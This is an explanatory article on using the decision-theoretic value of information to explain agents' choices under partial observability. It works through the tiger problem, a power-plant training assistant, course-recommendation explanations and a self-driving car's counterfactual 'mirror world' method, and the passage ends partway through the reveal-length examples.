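# Value of Information as an Explanation of Agents' Decisions Under Partial Observability

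## The tiger problem: what a fact is worth to an agent that cannot see everything

Value of information, a quantity from decision theory, measures how much better a decision maker can expect to do with a given piece of information than without it. Decision analysts have used it since the 1960s to judge whether a test or an inspection is worth its price, and researchers in artificial intelligence now also use it to explain what a machine did. Suppose a self-driving car brakes on a road that looks empty to a pedestrian. A parked lorry may be blocking the car's view of a crossing. An explanation can name the fact that the car lacked, and the value of information measures how much better the car could have expected to do if it had known whether anyone was crossing.

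An agent is any system that repeatedly chooses actions and collects rewards or penalties for them. The usual mathematical model for an agent whose sensors show it only part of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, lists the inspection of machines and bridges among the classic examples. Someone has to decide when to look for damage, but looking means stopping the machine or closing the bridge, and an inspection can still miss some flaws. The tiger problem has the same tradeoff between acting and finding out, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

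### Two doors and a growl

An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other, as decided by a fair coin toss. The agent earns 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen, and will then hear a growl that seems to come from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the prize door 15% of the time.

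Later papers usually trace the problem to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), although the documentation of a POMDP package on R-universe, a repository of R software, credits a 1994 paper by the same three researchers. The four numbers have become standard, and *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020), for instance, uses all of them. What happens after a door opens varies more. In the classic game, the tiger moves to a random door and play continues. In *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023), opening a door ends the game, which also has a fixed maximum length. This section uses the 2023 version, with at most three decisions, and counts points earned late as much as points earned early.

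As a POMDP, the game has two states (tiger left, tiger right), three actions (open left, open right, listen) and two observations (growl left, growl right). A transition function gives the probability that an action changes one state into another. Listening leaves the tiger where it is. An observation function gives the probability of each growl when the agent listens, which is 85% for the tiger's side and 15% for the other. A reward function gives the points for each action in each state.

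The agent never observes the state itself. It hears only growls, and the best response to a growl from the left depends on whether an earlier growl came from the left or the right, so the agent needs memory. A full record of the past would grow without limit. Spaan describes the standard remedy, which is to compress the record into a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state based on everything the agent has done and observed. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) states the theorem that there is always an optimal policy that depends on the history only through the belief. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, and its expected utility, or value, is the average total reward it earns from a given belief.

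In the tiger problem one number is enough to describe the belief, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Bayes' rule updates it. Multiply the old probability of each state by the chance of the observation in that state, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. After a first growl from the left,

belief in "left" = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) approximates this same step with random samples and also gets 0.85. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.970. A second growl from the right cancels the first and returns the belief to 0.5. The second update is easy to get wrong. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) works through the game with 80% hearing accuracy and gives a belief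 of 96% after two matching growls, but Bayes' rule gives 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%.

### Three decisions, worked backwards

When the agent's belief is 50/50, opening either door has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. We can find out what else the agent could do by working backwards from the last decision.

Suppose the agent has one decision left and gives probability q to the tiger being behind the door it suspects. Opening the other door is worth 10q − 100(1 − q), or 110q − 100. Listening has a reward of −1 and no further benefit, because no later decision can use the growl, as *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) also points out. The agent cannot do nothing, so listening is the way to pass with the smallest loss. Opening beats listening when 110q − 100 > −1, or q > 0.9. *Convex Is Back* (Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues, 2025) derives the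 same threshold. The game is therefore worth −1 at a belief of 0.5 and also at 0.85, where opening would be worth −6.5. At 0.970 the agent opens the other door, for an expected reward of 6.678.

With two decisions left and a belief of 0.85, the agent should listen. The new growl matches the earlier one with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. In that case the belief rises to 0.970 and the agent opens the other door. With probability 0.255 the growls conflict, the belief falls back to 0.5, and the agent wastes its last decision on one more listen. The value is

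−1 + 0.745 × 6.678 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.72.

With two decisions left and a belief of 0.5, the agent's expected reward is much lower. One growl raises its belief only to 0.85, which is too low to justify opening a door, so it listens twice for a total reward of −2.

With all three decisions ahead and a belief of 0.5, the agent loses 1 point by listening and moves to a belief of 0.85 with two decisions left. The expected value of the game is therefore −1 + 3.72 = 2.72. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the same figure. Two correct growls have probability 0.7225 and lead to a total of 8 points (10 for the prize, less 2 for listening). Two wrong growls have probability 0.0225 and lead to −102. Conflicting growls have probability 0.255 and lead to −3. The average is 5.78 − 2.295 − 0.765 = 2.72.

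### What the tiger's place is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the value of information its modern definition in 1966. In his example, as an article on the website cur.at retells it, a firm must bid without knowing its competitor's bid. With the article's figures, the firm's best bid is 966.2, for an expected profit of 421.8. Howard asked how much the firm should be willing to pay a clairvoyant to reveal the competing bid. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) formally defines the value of perfect information about an uncertain quantity as the price at which the decision maker is indifferent between buying the answer and deciding without it.

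Many authors, including most who write about POMDPs, use a simpler formula:

value of information = expected utility with the information − expected utility without it.

Poh and Horvitz note that the two definitions generally agree only for a risk-neutral decision maker, one who cares only about the average amount. Someone who fears a large loss may pay more or less than the difference in averages. The tiger agent is risk-neutral about its points, so the two definitions agree in its case.

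An agent that knows where the tiger is opens the other door at once and collects 10. Without that knowledge, the most it can expect is 2.72. The value of information about the tiger's location is therefore 7.28. Howard's price is also 7.28, because an agent that gives up that much to learn the location and then earns 10 is left with 2.72, the same amount it could expect without the information.

Information is seldom perfect. Suppose that a bystander gives the agent one free hint before the game begins, and that the hint is right 85% of the time, like a growl. The belief moves to 0.85 with all three decisions still to come. The agent listens once. If the growl matches the hint, the belief stands at 0.970 with two decisions left, and opening is worth 6.678 against 6.619 for listening again, so the agent narrowly prefers to open. If the growl conflicts with the hint, the agent is back at 0.5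 with two decisions left, worth −2. The total is

−1 + 0.745 × 6.678 + 0.255 × (−2) = 3.465,

and the hint has raised the value by only 0.745. The reason for such a small gain is that the agent could have bought much the same clue itself for 1 point. When the first two clues agree, which happens 74.5% of the time, the free hint saves that point. When they conflict, the agent ends up paying for three listens with or without the hint.

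The number of decisions left changes the picture a good deal, even though the belief starts at 50/50 and the hint is equally accurate in every row:

| Decisions left | Value with no help | Value knowing the tiger's place | Value after one free hint | Worth of the truth | Worth of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 10 | −1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 10 | 3.72 | 12 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 10 | 3.465 | 7.28 | 0.745 |

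With one decision left, the hint is worthless, because an agent that is only 0.85 sure where the tiger is still won't open a door. With two decisions left, the hint is worth a great deal, because the agent can listen once and open a door if what it hears matches the hint. Without the hint, it wouldn't have time to gather two clues and then act on them. With three decisions left, the agent can gather both clues itself, so it needs the hint less. The value of a fact therefore always depends on the particular decision problem, including the agent's other ways of getting information.

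The zero in the first row illustrates the general principle that information has value only if it might change a choice. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give an example with a stock and a bond. The bond is always worth 1. The stock is worth 3 in a good state, which has probability 2/3, and −4 in a bad one. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so an investor who doesn't know the state buys the bond. An investor who learns the state first buys the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an average of 7/3, so the information is worth 4/3. All of that value comes from the good state, where the investor gains 2 by buying the stock instead of the bond, since in the bad state the investor would have bought the bond anyway.

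### Points and bits

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a settled fact. Information gain is the drop in entropy when a belief changes, so it measures how much uncertainty a hint removes. Dixon defines it separately from the value of information, as a diagnostic for the quality of beliefs.

In the tiger problem, information gain and worth diverge. The truth about the tiger removes the whole bit of uncertainty, while the 85% hint removes 0.39 bits and leaves 0.61. With three decisions left, the hint provides 39% of the bits that the truth does, but only about 10% of the points. The hint's information gain is 0.39 bits in every row of the table above, but its worth ranges from 0 to 5.72. If a second coin toss had decided the colour of the wallpaper, a report on the colour would remove a full bit and be worth nothing. Poh and Horvitz prove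 more generally that perfect information about an uncertain quantity has zero value if the quantity has no bearing on the payoff once the action is fixed.

Reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits, can still be a useful substitute for the true value of information when that value is hard to compute. Pokharel studied POMCP, a planner that estimates the value of actions by simulating many random futures, in a maze with two identical hallways. One room held a reward of 100 and another a penalty of 100, and their positions depended on which hallway the agent was in. The agent could identify its hallway only by taking a detour long before it had to choose a room. Over 100 runs, the ordinary planner never took the detour and averaged close to zero. When Pokharel added a bonus for actions that reduce entropy, the planner took the detour almost every time. The bonus worked well partly because the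 maze contained little else to be uncertain about. In an environment full of irrelevant details, such a bonus could lead the agent to investigate them, although Pokharel's version reduces this risk somewhat by shrinking the bonus as simulations accumulate.

### Why free information cannot hurt an optimal agent

No value in the table is negative, and this holds in every POMDP for an agent that plans optimally. Informally, this is because the agent can ignore what it hears.

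Fix any plan, including its instructions for what to do after each future observation. The plan has some expected utility in each state, and its expected utility at a belief is the average of these, weighted by the belief. Now let an agent with belief b receive a free observation o, which changes its belief to b_o. Before the observation arrives, the agent does not know which new belief it will hold, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to b. (A free hint in the tiger problem leads to 0.85 or to 0.15, each with probability one half, and the average is 0.5.) An agent that ignores the observation and carries on with its old best plan will therefore earn on average exactly what it expected before, V(b). An agent that reconsiders can pick the best plan for b_o each time, and the best plan is at least as good as the old one. So

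sum over o of P(o) × V(b_o) ≥ V(b),

and the value of the observation, the left side minus the right, is zero or more.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove the theorem for POMDPs by this route. Poh and Horvitz have a one-line version for a single decision. In a grid of probability-weighted payoffs, with a row for each action and a column for each state, the sum of the best entries from each column is at least as large as the sum of any single row.

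Plotting the value function gives the same result. The expected utility of a fixed plan, drawn against the belief, is a straight line. The value function is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is always convex, meaning that it bends upwards. With one decision left in the tiger problem, there are three lines, one for each action. Their upper edge starts at 10 where the agent is sure that the tiger is on the right, falls to −1 where the probability that it is on the left reaches 0.1, stays level until 0.9 and climbs back to 10. Spaan's intuitive explanation for the shape is that an agent that is less uncertain about the state can better predict what will follow, and so can choose better.

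The value of information is the gap, at the current belief, between the curve and a straight line joining the curve's points at the beliefs the information might produce. The line's height there is the expected utility with the information, and the curve's height is the expected utility without it. With three decisions left and a current belief of 0.5, the line between the two certain beliefs is at 10 and the curve is at 2.72, so the gap is 7.28. The line between 0.15 and 0.85, the beliefs the hint might produce, is at 3.465, so the gap is 0.745. With one decision left, the curve is flat between 0.15 and 0.85, so the line coincides with it and the hint has no value.

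The theorem assumes that the information is free, that the agent updates its belief correctly, and that it can then choose the best plan. If a regulator dictates how a bridge owner responds to an inspection, the last condition fails, and more information can lower the owner's expected utility.

Agents that learn by trial and error may fail to meet the conditions simply because their value estimates are inaccurate. Koutas and colleagues trained neural networks on the tiger problem with perfect hearing and plotted the value functions of six of them, most of which were not convex. The value of information computed from such a function could be negative even though the information would not harm an optimal agent. When the researchers penalized violations of convexity during training, the functions became closer to convex, and the agents performed better with imperfect hearing, which they had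 not encountered in training. The best agents did equally well with and without the penalty, so the improvement was in reliability.

### Good on average, bad today

The theorem concerns an average over everything the agent considers possible, so free information can still leave even a perfect planner worse off in a single case. With three decisions left, the agent expects to earn 2.72 without the hint. If the hint is right, the agent earns 7.2 on average, a gain of 4.48. If the hint is wrong, the average drops to −17.7, a loss of 20.42, because there is a 15% chance that the next growl is also wrong and sends the agent through the tiger's door. Weighting the gain by 0.85 and the loss by 0.15 gives the same average gain of 0.745 as before.

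Extra information can lower the agent's reward even in the state it rightly considers most likely. Suppose the agent has heard two growls from the left, believes "left" with probability 0.970, and has one decision remaining. It is about to open the right-hand door when it gets a third growl for free. If the tiger is on the left, the growl can only hurt, because 15% of the time it comes from the wrong side and the agent leaves the door shut and misses the prize. This lowers its reward by 1.65 points on average. If the tiger is on the right, the growl will probably stop the agent from opening that door, which raises its reward by 84.15 points on average. The second state has a probability of only 3%, but that is enough to make the growl worth 0.94 points on average across both states.

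A true report can backfire in this way when it covers only some features of the state, because the hidden features may happen to favour the old plan. A complete and true report cannot, since the best plan for the actual state does at least as well there, in expectation, as any other plan. This matters when people use the value of information to explain behaviour, because an observer who knows the full state may see that a fact would have led the agent astray, even though the agent, given its belief, would have been right to give up some reward to learn it. The fact's value averaged over the agent's belief better explains why the agent acted as it did, because the agent had to choose without knowing which state it was in.

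### Knowing and finding out

The agent listens because, at the start of the game, listening is worth 2.72 and opening a door is worth −45. Pokharel defines the value of information as the value of an information-gathering action minus the value of the best alternative, which for the first listen is 47.72. This is a sound measure of how strongly the agent should prefer listening, but most of it has nothing to do with information. A deaf agent, which would learn nothing from the growls, would still do best to listen three times, for a total reward of −3, because even uninformative listening is better than opening a door at random. By Pokharel's formula, the value of information for this agent would be 42.

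The remaining 5.72 comes from hearing the growl. An agent that takes the first listening action but hears nothing still assigns each door a probability of 0.5 with two decisions left, and its expected total reward is −3. An agent that hears the growl can expect 2.72. The growl therefore adds 5.72, several times the 1 that listening subtracts. Being told where the tiger is would be worth 13 to the deaf agent and 7.28 to the hearing one. These values also differ by 5.72 because the hearing agent already gains that much from the growl.

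The same choice of baseline causes a problem in the paper by Arora and colleagues. In their game, the right door earns 100, the wrong door earns 0, and listening costs 1 and reveals the truth. They define the value of information relative to the best plan before the observation arrives. That plan is to listen and then open, which is worth 99, so a free report of the tiger's place is worth only 1. They then argue that planners which never gather information fall short by at least the value of the information minus its cost. With a value of 1 and a cost of 1, this minimum shortfall would be zero, but opening a door at random actually loses 49. The formula gives that figure only if the informed agent is compared with one that cannot listen, for whom the truth is worth 50.

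Arora and colleagues criticize planners that simplify a POMDP by assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. They argue that such a planner will never listen, because an agent that knows the state has no use for listening. The tiger problem does not quite support this. The planner subtracts 1 for listening and adds the 100 it expects to collect once it knows the state, so it scores listening at 99. It scores opening a door at 50, so it listens. But it listens for a bad reason. It would do so even if listening told it nothing, because it assumes it will learn the state whatever it does.

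This planner's first move looks the same as that of an agent that listens in order to hear the growl. A rule that describes their behaviour may not distinguish them either. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, for instance, uses recorded runs to recover the minimum confidence at which a planner opens a door, and with the standard rewards the simplifying planner also keeps listening until its belief passes 0.9. The two would behave differently if they could also wait in silence for a 1-point penalty and the penalty for the first listen were raised. The optimal agent would accept a penalty up to 5.72 points larger for listening than for waiting, while the simplifying planner would switch to waiting as soon as the penalty for listening was any larger.

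## A power-plant training assistant: changing the fact instead of the knowledge

The tiger agent has to act without seeing the tiger. In the 2000s, researchers in Mexico worked on a case where an automated planner could read every gauge but the person it advised did not understand the advice. Their software trained operators of a combined-cycle power plant, which uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. The steam passes through a drum that separates it from leftover water. In some emergencies the water level in the drum becomes unstable, and the operator has to steady it with the valves for incoming water and outgoing steam.

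In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues describe the plant with four variables: drum pressure, steam flow, feedwater flow and electricity generated. They treat the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP in which the agent always sees the whole state. Solving the MDP gives the best action in each state and that state's value, V. While a trainee works on a simulator, the software compares each move with the optimal plan. If the trainee does the wrong thing, or the right thing at the wrong time, the screen shows the correct action and a reason for it.

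At first a human expert wrote the explanations. Each centred on a single "relevant variable", highlighted on a diagram of the plant. In one case the correct action was to close the feedwater valve, and the relevant variable was generation, because the plant was producing no electricity. Writing the explanations took the expert a long time, so the researchers looked for a way to compute the relevant variable from the MDP.

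### The two-stage rule

Start from the plant's current state. Pick one variable, keep the other three as they are, and run the chosen variable through all its possible values, looking up V each time. The variable's score is

highest V found − lowest V found.

The variable with the highest score is the relevant one. If several variables tie, a second stage counts the altered states of each in which the best action differs from the current best action, and the variable with the highest count is chosen.

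Suppose the plant is generating nothing, the drum pressure is normal, and V is 60. With generation switched on, V would be 90. With generation off, V would be 40 at low pressure and 70 at high pressure. Both variables score 30, so the second stage determines which one is relevant. If the best action changes when generation comes on but stays the same at every pressure, the relevant variable is generation.

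The rule has some odd properties. The first score does not depend on the variable's present value, so generation scores the same whether or not the plant is generating, as long as the other three variables match. The second stage favours variables with many possible values. In the example, if the best action changed at both low and high pressure, pressure would score two and generation one, even though the action also changed at generation's only other setting. The rule can also require the value of a plant state that could not occur. Where steam drives the generator, for instance, it may use V for full generation with no steam flow.

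Once the software has the relevant variable, it searches a database of plant knowledge for that variable, the recommended action and the component involved, then fills in a template. If the advice concerns the feedwater valve, a novice also gets some general information about valves, but an advanced operator does not.

### Ten cases and ten trainees

Elizalde and colleagues compared the rule with the expert's choices in 10 cases. The first stage left ties in some of them, but after the second stage the rule had selected the expert's variable every time. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since picking one of the four variables at random would match the expert in all 10 cases about once in a million attempts. But 10 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the rule would agree with the expert in new cases. A rule that agreed only 74% of the time would still match all 10 choices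 in about one test out of 20. The comparison also used only one expert, and if that expert often chose the same variable, a much cruder rule could have scored well too.

A larger comparison, with 30 states, had less perfect results. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) describes this test, which treated the two stages as separate rules, and reports strong agreement with the expert "in general". At least for this plant, the researchers preferred the rule based on V to the one that counts changes of action, because the V rule gave more specific answers and was very accurate.

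An earlier experiment tested whether the expert's explanations help people learn. It put 10 potential users with different levels of experience into two groups. Both groups saw the recommended actions and their own errors, but only one also saw the explanations. Everyone then faced similar emergencies without the assistant, and the group that had seen explanations needed significantly fewer attempts to reach the goal without errors. The design sensibly separated the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. But with about five people in each group, a few quick learners could account for much of the difference, so the experiment gives little idea of how large the benefit is. It also tested explanations that a person had written, and the automatic ones could be worse even when they highlight the same variable.

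Elizalde and colleagues planned to test the automatic explanations by comparing trainees who had the full assistant with trainees who had only the simulator. That comparison could not have shown whether any improvement came from the explanations or from the advice. dblp's *Francisco Elizalde* lists a later workshop paper, *Expert Evaluation of Probabilistic Explanations* (2009), whose title suggests that the judges were experts. Experts can judge whether an explanation is correct and complete, but finding out whether trainees learn from it requires testing trainees.

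### A different world or a better-informed agent

The relevant-variable method and the value of information both rely on a counterfactual about a single variable. Elizalde's rule changes the state of the plant, comparing the actual state with one in which generation is on instead of off. The planner sees the change and responds to it. The value of information keeps the plant's state the same and changes what the agent knows when it chooses. This is counterfactual information, meaning information the agent is imagined to have or lack in the same world.

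For the original assistant, being told any of the four variables has zero value because the planner already knows them all, even though Generation can be highly relevant in Elizalde's sense. Information can have value only when something is hidden. In *Towards a POMDP-based Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants*, Reyes Ballesteros and Spaan (2010) point out that something usually is hidden in a real plant, because sensors are noisy and some events do not show up on any gauge. One such event is a load rejection, in which the plant suddenly loses its electrical load. The water level in the drum then rises, and the ordinary control system closes the feedwater valve, although the drum needs more water. Reyes Ballesteros and Spaan propose turning the MDP into a POMDP with a hidden yes-or-no variable for load rejection. The assistant would update its belief from clues, such as actions that fail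 to have their usual effect. They suggest that the model could also include observations of the operator's mood, since the operator carries out the recommendations.

A simplified version of this problem, with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two methods can be. An operator sees the water level rise and has one decision to make, whether to close the feedwater valve or open it. The chance of a load rejection is 20%. The points for each choice are:

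| | No load rejection (80%) | Load rejection (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 10 | −20 |
| Open the valve | 0 | 10 |

The operator also doesn't know today's electricity price, which is equally likely to be high or low. A high price adds 100 points whatever the operator does with the valve.

At a low price, closing the valve is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and opening it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The uncertain price adds an average of 50 to both. The operator therefore closes the valve and expects 54 points.

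If the operator learned the price, they would still close the valve, expecting 104 points if the price were high and 4 if it were low. The average is still 54, so the value of information about the price is zero. If the operator instead learned whether there was a load rejection, they could choose the right valve setting and earn 10 points in either case. The average total would rise to 60, so that information is worth 6 points.

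The two-stage rule ranks the two facts in the opposite order. It uses V, the value when the operator can see everything. Changing the price from low to high raises V by 100. Changing "no load rejection" to "load rejection" doesn't change V, because a fully informed operator opens the valve and still earns 10. The price is therefore the relevant variable. The second stage would have picked the load rejection, but it only breaks ties, so it isn't used here.

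| Fact | Change in V when the fact changes | Altered states with a different best action | Value of knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Load rejection | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The tiger problem has the same feature. Moving the tiger from the left door to the right leaves V at 10, although knowing its location was worth 7.28 with three decisions left.

For a trainee who asks why the assistant recommended closing the valve, the price is a poor answer, because it greatly affects how good the situation is but not which action is better. The second stage does better because it looks for changes in the action, but it ignores how likely they are and how much they matter. The value of information takes both into account. In the example, there is a 20% chance that the operator would learn of a load rejection, open the valve and gain 30 points, so the information is worth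 6. If the chance were only 1%, the information would be worth 0.3. If opening the valve during a load rejection earned −19 instead of 10, switching would gain only 1 point, and the information would be worth 0.2. The second stage would give a count of one in all three cases.

The rule's good record at the power plant does not contradict this. Variables such as generation can affect both the value of the plant's state and the right valve setting. When the variables that affect one also affect the other, the rule will tend to agree with an expert. Its record is no reason to trust it in a problem where variables affect the state's value but not the right action, or the reverse.

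Some later methods still change the world but avoid the problem with the price. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling and Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as the most similar state in which the policy would choose a different action. It measures a feature's importance by how few changes are needed to produce a different action. A change in the price alone could never be an explanation, because it would never make the operator open the valve. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) places Elizalde's method among explanations by "state factors" and argues that other parts of the model can be causes too. In one of its test cases, two of the rewards cause a move to the left, and a method that uses only state variables could not find them.

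### Explaining an action by what it leads to

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain an action by its likely consequences. They object that Elizalde's method, in its 2007 version, reports only one variable and looks only one step ahead. (The 2008 rule uses V, which does include later rewards, but it still selects a single variable.)

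Their method splits the value of the best action into terms. Each term is the expected number of times the agent will reach a certain kind of situation, multiplied by the reward for being there. The software adds terms to the explanation one at a time, largest first. It stops when the included terms would make the action better than every alternative even if everything left out earned the lowest possible reward. Suppose a choice of courses gives a student a 90% chance of meeting one degree requirement and an 80% chance of meeting another, and each is worth 100 points if met and zero if not. The choice is worth 170 points. If the next best choice is worth 75, the explanation needs only the first requirement, which contributes 90 points. If the next best is worth 120, the explanation needs both.

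Khan and colleagues tried this on a model of course selection at the University of Waterloo, built from the records of 14,000 students. One term was enough to explain the choice in 134 of the 182 situations they tested, and two were enough in the rest. Explanations were longer when the decision was closer. On average, the second-best choice was worth 46% as much as the best where one term was enough, and 81% as much where two were needed.

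The researchers also showed recommendations to 37 computer science students, who gave 111 ratings of the automatic explanations. In 71% of the ratings, the students said the explanation had given them extra information that helped them decide. They initially disagreed with the recommendation 26 times and changed their minds in 9 of those cases. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned things the model left out, such as career plans. When asked what was most convincing, 57% chose the automatic explanation together with a human adviser's, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the automatic one alone.

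Some students wanted to know how the other choices compared, but the wording of the explanations made this hard to tell. One sample explanation recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to a completed degree "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The software uses "as high as any other action" whether the recommended action's figure equals the next highest or is almost twice as high, so a reader may mistake a clear advantage for a tie.

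A minimal sufficient explanation can also include facts that don't affect the choice. In the valve example, with a high price and no load rejection, closing the valve earns 110 points and opening it earns 100. The 10 points for the valve setting don't exceed 100 on their own, so the explanation must also include the 100 points from the price, even though the operator would get them either way.

Khan and colleagues' second test problem was a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. Its original designers built it as a POMDP because the system cannot reliably detect which step the person has reached. Khan and colleagues converted it to an MDP by assuming the system could observe everything, and left POMDPs for future work. Their explanations could therefore give a caregiver reasons for a prompt, but could not show that a bad prompt resulted from something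 the system had failed to observe.

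## A self-driving car at a crossroads: revealing hidden facts for several steps

In *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) explain an agent's behaviour by the information it lacks. Their method, Sequential Information Probing, calculates how much better an agent would do if it could see chosen features of the state for several steps before returning to its ordinary sensors.

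The main example is a self-driving car at a crossroads. The car can drive straight on, which is more efficient, or turn right, and it should spend little time waiting. Traffic in two lanes, L1 and L2, can get in its way. If the car could see both lanes perfectly, it would wait for the cars in L2 to pass and then move into the junction. From there it would drive straight on if L1 was clear and turn right if L1 had become blocked.

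The car's actual sensors give it better traffic estimates with each step it stands still and worse ones with each step it moves. The car therefore waits until it has a good estimate of L2, then turns right. It would not go straight even if it began with perfect knowledge of both lanes, because it would start to lose track of L1 as soon as it moved, and waiting in the middle of the junction for a better estimate is dangerous.

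The car sometimes turns right because it can't see both lanes, though someone watching might conclude that it simply prefers to turn right. If it could see both lanes for one step, it would leave sooner because it wouldn't have to wait for its estimates to improve, but it would still turn right. If it could see them for several steps, it would sometimes drive straight on. A one-step test would therefore miss part of how the lack of information affects the car's route.

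### The original world and the mirror world

The method uses two models. The original world is the POMDP the agent actually faces. The mirror world has the same states, actions, rewards and probabilities, but the agent sees the chosen features perfectly. Mahmud and colleagues first calculate the agent's expected utility in the original world, starting from its current belief. They then calculate its expected utility from the same belief if it spends some number of steps in the mirror world before returning to the original world for the rest of the task. The difference between the two is the value of information about those features. They repeat this for every subset of the features.

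Unlike Elizalde's rule for the power plant, the mirror world leaves the traffic as it is and changes only what the car can see.

A patent on the method, reproduced in Justia's *Vehicle decision making using sequential information probing*, describes a car preparing to turn right while another vehicle approaches from the left. The sensors cannot determine which of two lanes the vehicle is in, and it would cross the car's path from only one of them. The car may wait just to determine the lane, which the mirror world would reveal at once.

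When the agent sees a feature, it updates its belief in the simplest possible way. It keeps the probability of every state that agrees with what it has seen, sets the rest to zero, and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose a car has the following belief about two lanes:

| | L2 clear | L2 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| L1 clear | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L1 blocked | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the car sees that L1 is clear, it drops the bottom row and divides the top row by 0.6. The probability that L2 is clear rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the car has not looked at L2. If it had seen that L1 was blocked, the probability would have fallen to 0.25. The value of seeing one feature therefore includes what it indicates about the others.

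### The formula

Let F be the revealed features, b the agent's belief, s the true state and K the number of steps for which the agent will see F. The expected utility with the reveal is

V_F,s(b, K) = R(b_F, a) + γ × expected value of V_F,s′(b′, K − 1).

Here b_F is the belief after the agent has seen F, a is the action its policy picks at that belief, and R is the expected reward for that action. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The worked examples of the crossroads and the tiger leave it out. After the action, the world moves to a new state s′, the agent moves to a new belief b′, and one fewer step of the reveal remains. The agent sees the current value of F at each step of the reveal, so it can follow a lane as it fills or empties. When K reaches zero, the reveal ends and the agent's expected utility is the ordinary V.

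The agent does not know the true state, so the value of information is an average over the states it considers possible:

VoI(b, F, K) = average over s drawn from b of [V_F,s(b, K) − V(b)].

The average is easy to misread if we look at one state at a time. Suppose a car is inside a junction. Going on has a utility of 10 if the lane is clear and −20 if it is blocked, and backing out has a utility of 0. The car is 80% sure that the lane is clear, so the expected utility of going on is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the car sees a clear lane, its expected utility rises from 4 to 10. If it sees a blocked lane, it backs out, and its expected utility falls from 4 to 0. The average change is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4, which is the value of the information.

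Seeing the blocked lane saved the car 20 points, despite the −4, because without the information it would have driven on and scored −20. When the lane was clear, the information gained the car nothing, because it would have driven on anyway. Counted this way, the average benefit is again 0.2 × 20 = 4, but all of it comes from the blocked lane. The term in square brackets measures the change in the car's expectations, so a developer who replays an incident and knows the true state should not use it as the benefit of the information on that occasion. The patent text on Justia could cause this confusion, because its formula gives the difference for one particular value of the feature and leaves out the average.

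Work on POMDPs also uses "value of information" in another sense. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) compares the expected utility of an agent that uses the observations it already gets with that of an agent that plans without them. In the tiger problem with three decisions left, this difference is 5.72, the same as the difference between the hearing agent and the deaf one. The paper's planner saves computation by ignoring observations wherever using them would add too little to the expected utility. But this measure covers only observations that the agent gets, whereas the mirror world is for detecting the lack of an observation that it never gets.

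### Three ways to end the reveal

The car must eventually return to the original world, and Mahmud and colleagues propose three ways for this to happen. In a guaranteed reveal (KS), the agent sees the features for exactly K steps. It knows this in advance and plans accordingly.

A random-length reveal, labelled GE, continues after each step with probability λ, so it lasts 1/(1 − λ) steps on average. The agent knows λ and plans accordingly, but never knows whether it will see the features at the next step.

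In an unanticipated reveal, labelled MY for "myopic", the agent sees the features for K steps but keeps its original policy. It updates its belief with each new fact, then acts as if it will receive no more such facts.

A smaller crossroads example, with invented numbers, shows how much this choice matters. The car first decides whether to take a detour, which earns 4 points and ends the task, or to enter the junction. If it enters, it can then go on, which earns 10 points if the lane is clear and loses 20 if it is not, or back out for 0 points. At each step, the lane has a 60% chance of being clear, regardless of whether it was clear before.

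Without help, the car would not know the hidden fact when it made the second decision. Going on would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the car would back out. Entering is therefore worth 0, so the car takes the detour and gets 4.

A one-step reveal shows the car the lane before its first decision. The lane is redrawn at random before the second decision, so the car can't use what it learned. It still takes the detour, and the value of the information is 0.

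If the reveal is guaranteed to last two steps, the car will also see the lane once the car is inside the junction. It can then go on if the lane is clear and back out if it is not, so entering has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 2 points more than the detour, so the value of the information is 2.

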